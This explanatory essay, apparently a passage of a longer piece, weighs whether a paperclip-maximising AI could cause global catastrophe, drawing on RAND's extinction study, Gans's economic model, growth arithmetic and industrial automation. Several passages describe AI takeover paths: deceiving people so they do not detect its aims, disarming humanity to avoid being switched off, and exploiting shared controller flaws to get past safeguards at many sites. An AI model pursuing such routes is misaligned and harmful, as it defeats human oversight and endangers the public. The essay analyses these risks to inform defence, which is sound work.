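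An optimiser set to minimise running costs, and which took no account of leaks, would also have switched off the refrigeration to save electricity. It would have needed control of the refrigerator, but no subgoals and no knowledge of the city outside. But it could have killed thousands only because somebody had stored tonnes of poison next to their homes. The paperclip plant holds nothing comparable, so its worst accident would probably be a fire.

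By the highest of Broughton's figures, Bhopal killed about 30,000 people. Killing 1% of the world's present population would take about 2,700 disasters of that size. They would have to happen close together, because governments would shut similar plants after the first few.

### How many sites could fail together

Suppose a region has 100 plants, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year. If the accidents are independent, the region has one a year on average, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is about one in 13 million.

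Now suppose all 100 plants use the same controller, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that a flaw in it causes an accident at every plant. The average number of accidents rises only from 1 a year to about 1.1, which nobody would notice in the accident records. But the chance of ten or more accidents in a year rises to about one in 1,000.

Software updates can create this kind of link between distant sites. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals in many countries on the same day. Similarly, a vendor that supplied one oven optimiser to a thousand factories could make all their ovens run too hot with one bad update. Each factory's own trip would still limit the overheating, as long as the vendor's software had no access to it.

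When plants share a supplier, its failure usually spreads stoppages rather than damage. If a region's only wire mill fails, the paperclip plants there run out of wire and stand idle, which hurts nobody directly. A stoppage is more serious when it leaves a waterworks without a treatment chemical, or hospitals and pumping stations without electricity.

Electricity grids also spread failures physically. When one power line fails, its load moves to other lines, which may then overload and switch off. In August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room while power lines were sagging into trees. The failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Most of them had it back within about two days, because engineers knew how to restart the grid and nothing interfered with their repairs. A program that kept interfering could do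 much more damage from the same initial failure.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, think robots could become another shared weakness. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker, possibly an AI system, that exploits a flaw common to many robots. In its regional example, hijacked vehicles, locomotives and drones attack the fuel stores around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports have a third of America's container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow, since trained people might be scarce if robots had taken over much of the repair work.

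This scenario assumes more capable AI and many more capable robots than exist today. Another RAND scenario gives an AI control of water and power supplies as well as robots and drones. In real industry, differences between plants limit how far one set of harmful commands can spread, as they did with Stuxnet. A simple command to stop would work at many more sites but do less harm at most of them.

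### Twenty-eight doublings

The thought experiment gets from one plant to the whole world through growth. The example plant makes 8 million clips a year, and at one gram each they weigh 8 tonnes. worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026) puts world steel output in 2025 at 1,848.9 million tonnes. After n doublings the plant makes 8 × 2ⁿ tonnes a year, so the number of doublings it needs to match the world's steelmakers is

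n = log₂(1,848,900,000 / 8) ≈ 27.8

For most of that growth, the plant would be too small to trouble anyone:

| Doublings | Tonnes a year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,200 | One clip for every person alive |
| 20 | 8.4 million | The world's fiftieth-largest steel company |
| 24 | 134 million | More than the largest, China Baowu |
| 27.8 | 1,849 million | All the steel companies together |

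How long this takes depends on the doubling time. World steel output was 189 million tonnes in 1950 and has since doubled every 23 years on average. Its fastest five-year growth in that period was 7.4% a year, from 1950 to 1955. India, which has been building unusually quickly, increased its steelmaking capacity by 28.8% over 2021–2025, according to the OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs*. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

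| Basis | Time per doubling | Time to match world steel output |
|---|---|---|
| An invented, very fast case | 1 month | 2.3 years |
| Binder's automated economy | 1 year | 28 years |
| World steel, 1950–55 | 9.7 years | 270 years |
| India's capacity, counted as four years' growth | 11 years | 300 years |
| World steel, 1950–2025 | 23 years | 630 years |

The size of the target matters much less. A target ten times as large would add only 3.3 doublings, and even the whole mass of the Earth, if a machine could use it all, is about 42 doublings beyond world steel output.

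A paperclip plant needs more machines to grow. It can't make them out of clips, so it has to buy or build them, and it would normally pay for them by selling clips. After ten doublings it would need to sell one clip a year to every person on Earth, and after twenty, more than 1,000 each. A program that funded its growth through honest sales would probably run out of customers somewhere between those two points, because most people would have all the clips they wanted. To continue, it would need another source of money or a way to take things by force.

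Demand limits real steelmakers too. World output fell by 2% in 2025, and S&P Global reports a further fall of 0.7% in the first half of 2026. The companies could have made more, but their customers did not want it.

### Energy, ore and consent

According to worldsteel, making a tonne of crude steel took 20.95 gigajoules of energy in 2024, not counting the energy needed to turn it into wire. Making the steel for the original plant takes about 168 gigajoules a year. That averages 5.3 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles running continuously. At the scale of world steel output, the average is about 1.2 terawatts, equal to the full output of 1,200 large power stations, although much of the energy comes from coal in the furnaces.

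A program in the clip plant would need ships, ports, railways and fuel to bring in iron ore, and each of these depends on its own suppliers of spare parts. Mines produced about 2.6 billion tonnes of ore in 2024, and two thirds of it was exported. Australia and Brazil supplied about three quarters of those exports, so their governments could cut off much of the trade.

At first the program could get more wire just by ordering it, since a wire mill has no reason to refuse a slightly larger order each year. After 20 doublings the plant would still be using less than half a per cent of the world's steel. But it would be using all of it after fewer than eight more, and the last few doublings would take steel that people wanted for bridges, cars and hospitals.

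How fast output doubles determines whether the refusal would come soon enough. If people began to object after the twentieth doubling, they would have nearly 180 years to act at the historical pace of steel, almost eight years if output doubled every year, and about eight months if it doubled every month. Eight years seems long enough to cut off a company's ore and electricity, provided people still control the mines and power stations.

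But people do not always stop an industry when they learn that it does harm. If the companies that report to worldsteel are typical, steelmaking released about 3.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, decades after scientists first warned about climate change. Everyone in the supply chain can see the benefit of their own contract more easily than the industry's total effect. The clip industry would be easier to oppose, since almost nobody would benefit from its last few doublings.

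### How far factories can run without people

A program would not need anyone's cooperation if machines could mine, transport, build and repair everything it used. A factory that runs without staff is called a lights-out factory, because it doesn't need lighting. The Japanese company FANUC has long had one where robots make other robots, reportedly running unattended for up to 30 days at a time. People still design the products, supply the parts and deal with faults the machines cannot fix.

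A plant can run unattended much more easily than it can keep itself repaired. Suppose the clip plant has 100 machines, each of which breaks down on average once in 8,000 hours, and any breakdown stops the line. The line then stops about every 80 hours (about three days). If robots could fix 90% of these faults, the plant would run for 800 hours on average before it needed a person. To run for ten years without one, the robots would have to fix about 99.9% of the faults, including faults in the robots themselves.

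Some robots can already do simple maintenance. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot that changes its own battery, a planned job with a standard part in a known place. Repairing a cracked gearbox is harder because someone has to work out what has gone wrong, remove parts that may have rusted together and find a replacement that fits. The factory that makes the replacement also needs repairs.

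Vermeer and colleagues count driverless vehicles, drones and household robots among the millions of robots already in use, but most of these couldn't maintain a factory. They say developers are training general-purpose AI models for robots on text, images and other data, but must solve many problems before the models are practical. Even so, they think somebody could plausibly build a generally capable robot in the near future. They quote the Special Competitive Studies Program, which considers widespread use of humanoid robots within the next decade increasingly feasible.

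People could do much of the physical work at first. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how quickly AI could expand industry, suggests that AI systems could increase physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Robot factories would come next, and the essay estimates that they could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology and full automation of mental work. A tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, so the clip program would depend on robot factories for most of its growth.

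These estimates describe a whole economy run by AI that can do all the thinking people now do, not a program that sets the speeds of clip machines. Nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, comments that Binder's work shows such explosive growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

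### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published a study called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove this wrong. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside whether it would try. They examined three scenarios:

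- In a nuclear war, an AI might somehow launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. Vermeer's team thought that some people would still survive. They are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.
- In a pandemic, even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought that a combination of diseases might kill almost everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. They could not rule this scenario out.
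- In deliberate heating of the climate, carbon dioxide would not be enough. But a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. This is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year.

The last scenario came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team found it unclear how AI would help cause the heating.

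The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. It must have the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It must be able to control key physical systems, such as chemical factories or the means of launching weapons.
3. It must be able to survive and operate without human maintainers.
4. It must be able to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and do not detect what it is doing.

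A process optimiser has a very small part of the second capability and none of the others. Some language models can persuade and deceive, and people have given some of them tools, but they all run in data centres that people maintain. If an epidemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the study, as quoted in The Sociable.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on such dangers, disputes how much protection this gives. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that an AI in secure control of the world would not need to hurry. It could keep people working for it while they built the machines to replace them. This reasonably challenges the assumption that the deaths must come before the replacements. But the argument assumes that humanity has already lost control, so it does not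 explain how an AI could take control while people still maintained its computers and could stop doing so.

### Extinction as an aim or as a side effect

Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios "could happen by accident". In the thought experiment, however, people die as a side effect of the machine's paperclip production. If extinction can happen only when something aims to cause it, the thought experiment is wrong.

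He also accepts that someone might create an AI with all four capabilities "perhaps even unintentionally". The accident would be in how people built the system, which would then cause extinction on purpose. This is compatible with his claim and resembles the design mistake in Bostrom's paper, except that the goal of Bostrom's machine is to make paperclips, not to cause extinction.

A paperclip maximiser might pursue human extinction as an instrumental goal if it calculated that people would otherwise switch it off. More often, though, it would do better to disarm humanity than to kill everyone, because it would need only to stop people from interfering. A few thousand survivors on remote islands, without electricity or weapons, could not threaten its factories, and hunting them down would take resources that it could use to make clips.

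The side effect can still kill everyone if production spreads everywhere. A company that floods a valley for a reservoir has no objective concerning the snails there and doesn't search for survivors, but all the snails die because the water covers the whole valley. Similarly, a machine that kept turning land, water and air into factories would eventually reach the remote islands too.

RAND's scenarios differ because none of their weapons expands by itself to cover the Earth. After the bombs or the epidemic, somebody has to kill the survivors, and only an agent that wants everyone dead has a strong reason to do so. The study's claim is well supported for nuclear weapons and disease but weaker for greenhouse gases, where one of its reasons is that the AI would have to hide the work from people who would stop it. An industry that released the gases as waste would not have to hide them if nobody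 could shut it down.

A paperclip maximiser could cause a global catastrophe without a murderous objective, but it would need very great physical abilities. It would have to expand its industry over the whole planet, without human help and against the opposition of everyone whose land it took. RAND's AI would need to keep some machines running long enough to find the last survivors, which is difficult, but a paperclip maximiser would need an entire economy.

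Vermeer's team also set a stricter standard than global catastrophe, so their claim about accidents does not cover the collapse of society or a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm could be such an event, and nobody would have to intend it.

### Gans's economic argument

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that even a program that could become powerful might choose not to. He uses a "jungle" model, in which everyone has a strength between 0 and 1 and can take everything from anyone weaker instead of trading. In this model, an AI ends up with everything if it is stronger than every person and can always turn more resources into more clips.

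Both conditions need explaining. Clip machines use certain metals, so forests and oceans are of no use to a clip maker until it has invested in technology that can convert them. The AI also starts with a strength of zero and has to spend resources to become stronger. Gans shows that it will take everything if, for every strength s,

f(s) > c′(s)

where f(s) is the resources held by people of strength s, and c′(s) is the extra cost of becoming strong enough to take them.

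Suppose ten owners each have 100 tonnes of steel, and an AI has to use up steel to overpower them. The weakest owner takes 9 tonnes to overpower, the next takes a further 18, and so on up to 90 for the strongest. The AI gains more steel from each owner than it uses, so it overpowers all ten. If the amounts are instead 15, 30, 45 and so on, overpowering the seventh owner would use 105 tonnes to gain 100. The AI stops after six, and the four strongest owners keep their steel. In either case, an AI that starts with no steel can't overpower even the weakest owner. In Gans's model, the AI must therefore get its first resources without using any, perhaps by persuading someone to hand them over.

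After describing when the apocalypse would occur, Gans adds two assumptions that prevent it. The first is that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and the second is that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI would then have the same problem with the power-seeking AI that people have with the paperclip AI. The new AI would be stronger, would have a different goal and would use every resource to gain more power, leaving none for clips, so a paperclip AI that predicted this would never switch it on.

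The paperclip maximiser would still switch on a research AI, which could find better ways to make clips but couldn't seize anything. The maximiser would therefore have to get resources through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence would leave nobody worse off.

Gans considers two ways the argument could fail. First, the paperclip AI might give the stronger AI it creates the goal of fetching resources for it. Gans doubts this would work, because the stronger AI could never be certain it had fetched enough and would keep accumulating power in case it needed more. He is more worried by the second possibility, that an AI could improve itself and remain committed to its original goal. It would then have no need of a separate AI, and the apocalypse would again be possible. Gans writes that his paper cannot settle whether such self-improvement is possible.

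In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a summary for economists, Gans (2018) says the greater risk is that a person will deliberately create an AI with the goal of acquiring power. His argument does not cover that case, because it depends on an AI with some other goal choosing not to create such a rival.

### What heavy automation would change

Gans's argument is least reassuring when people have already given machines control of the economy. A program that controls a factory because its owner connected it there starts with some strength, which it gained without using resources or creating a stronger AI.

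Automation would also change the example of the ten owners. Suppose all ten use the same controllers, with the same flaw. Once the AI has used 9 tonnes to find a way past the first owner's controls, it can get past the other nine owners' controls with almost no more material, and the strongest owner is no better protected than the weakest. The AI Alignment Forum entry on the paperclip maximiser relies on a similar idea when it suggests that a system on the borderline of general intelligence could take over a heavily automated society with a narrow trick. The entry's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on a machine that can outthink everyone at everything.

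This view plausibly explains how an AI could gain control, but the AI would also have to keep the machines working. If the automated factories still needed technicians to fix one fault in ten, the AI would have to persuade or force them to keep working, and clip production would slow within weeks if they refused. If robots could make nearly all the repairs, people could no longer stop the AI by refusing to work and would have to cut off the power or destroy the equipment.

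The danger therefore depends partly on how companies automate. An optimiser would face a separate obstacle at each of ten companies if they used different controllers, kept hand-operated valves and employed staff who could still repair their own machines. These safeguards cost money every year, and their benefit is invisible as long as nothing goes wrong, as with the refrigeration unit at Bhopal.
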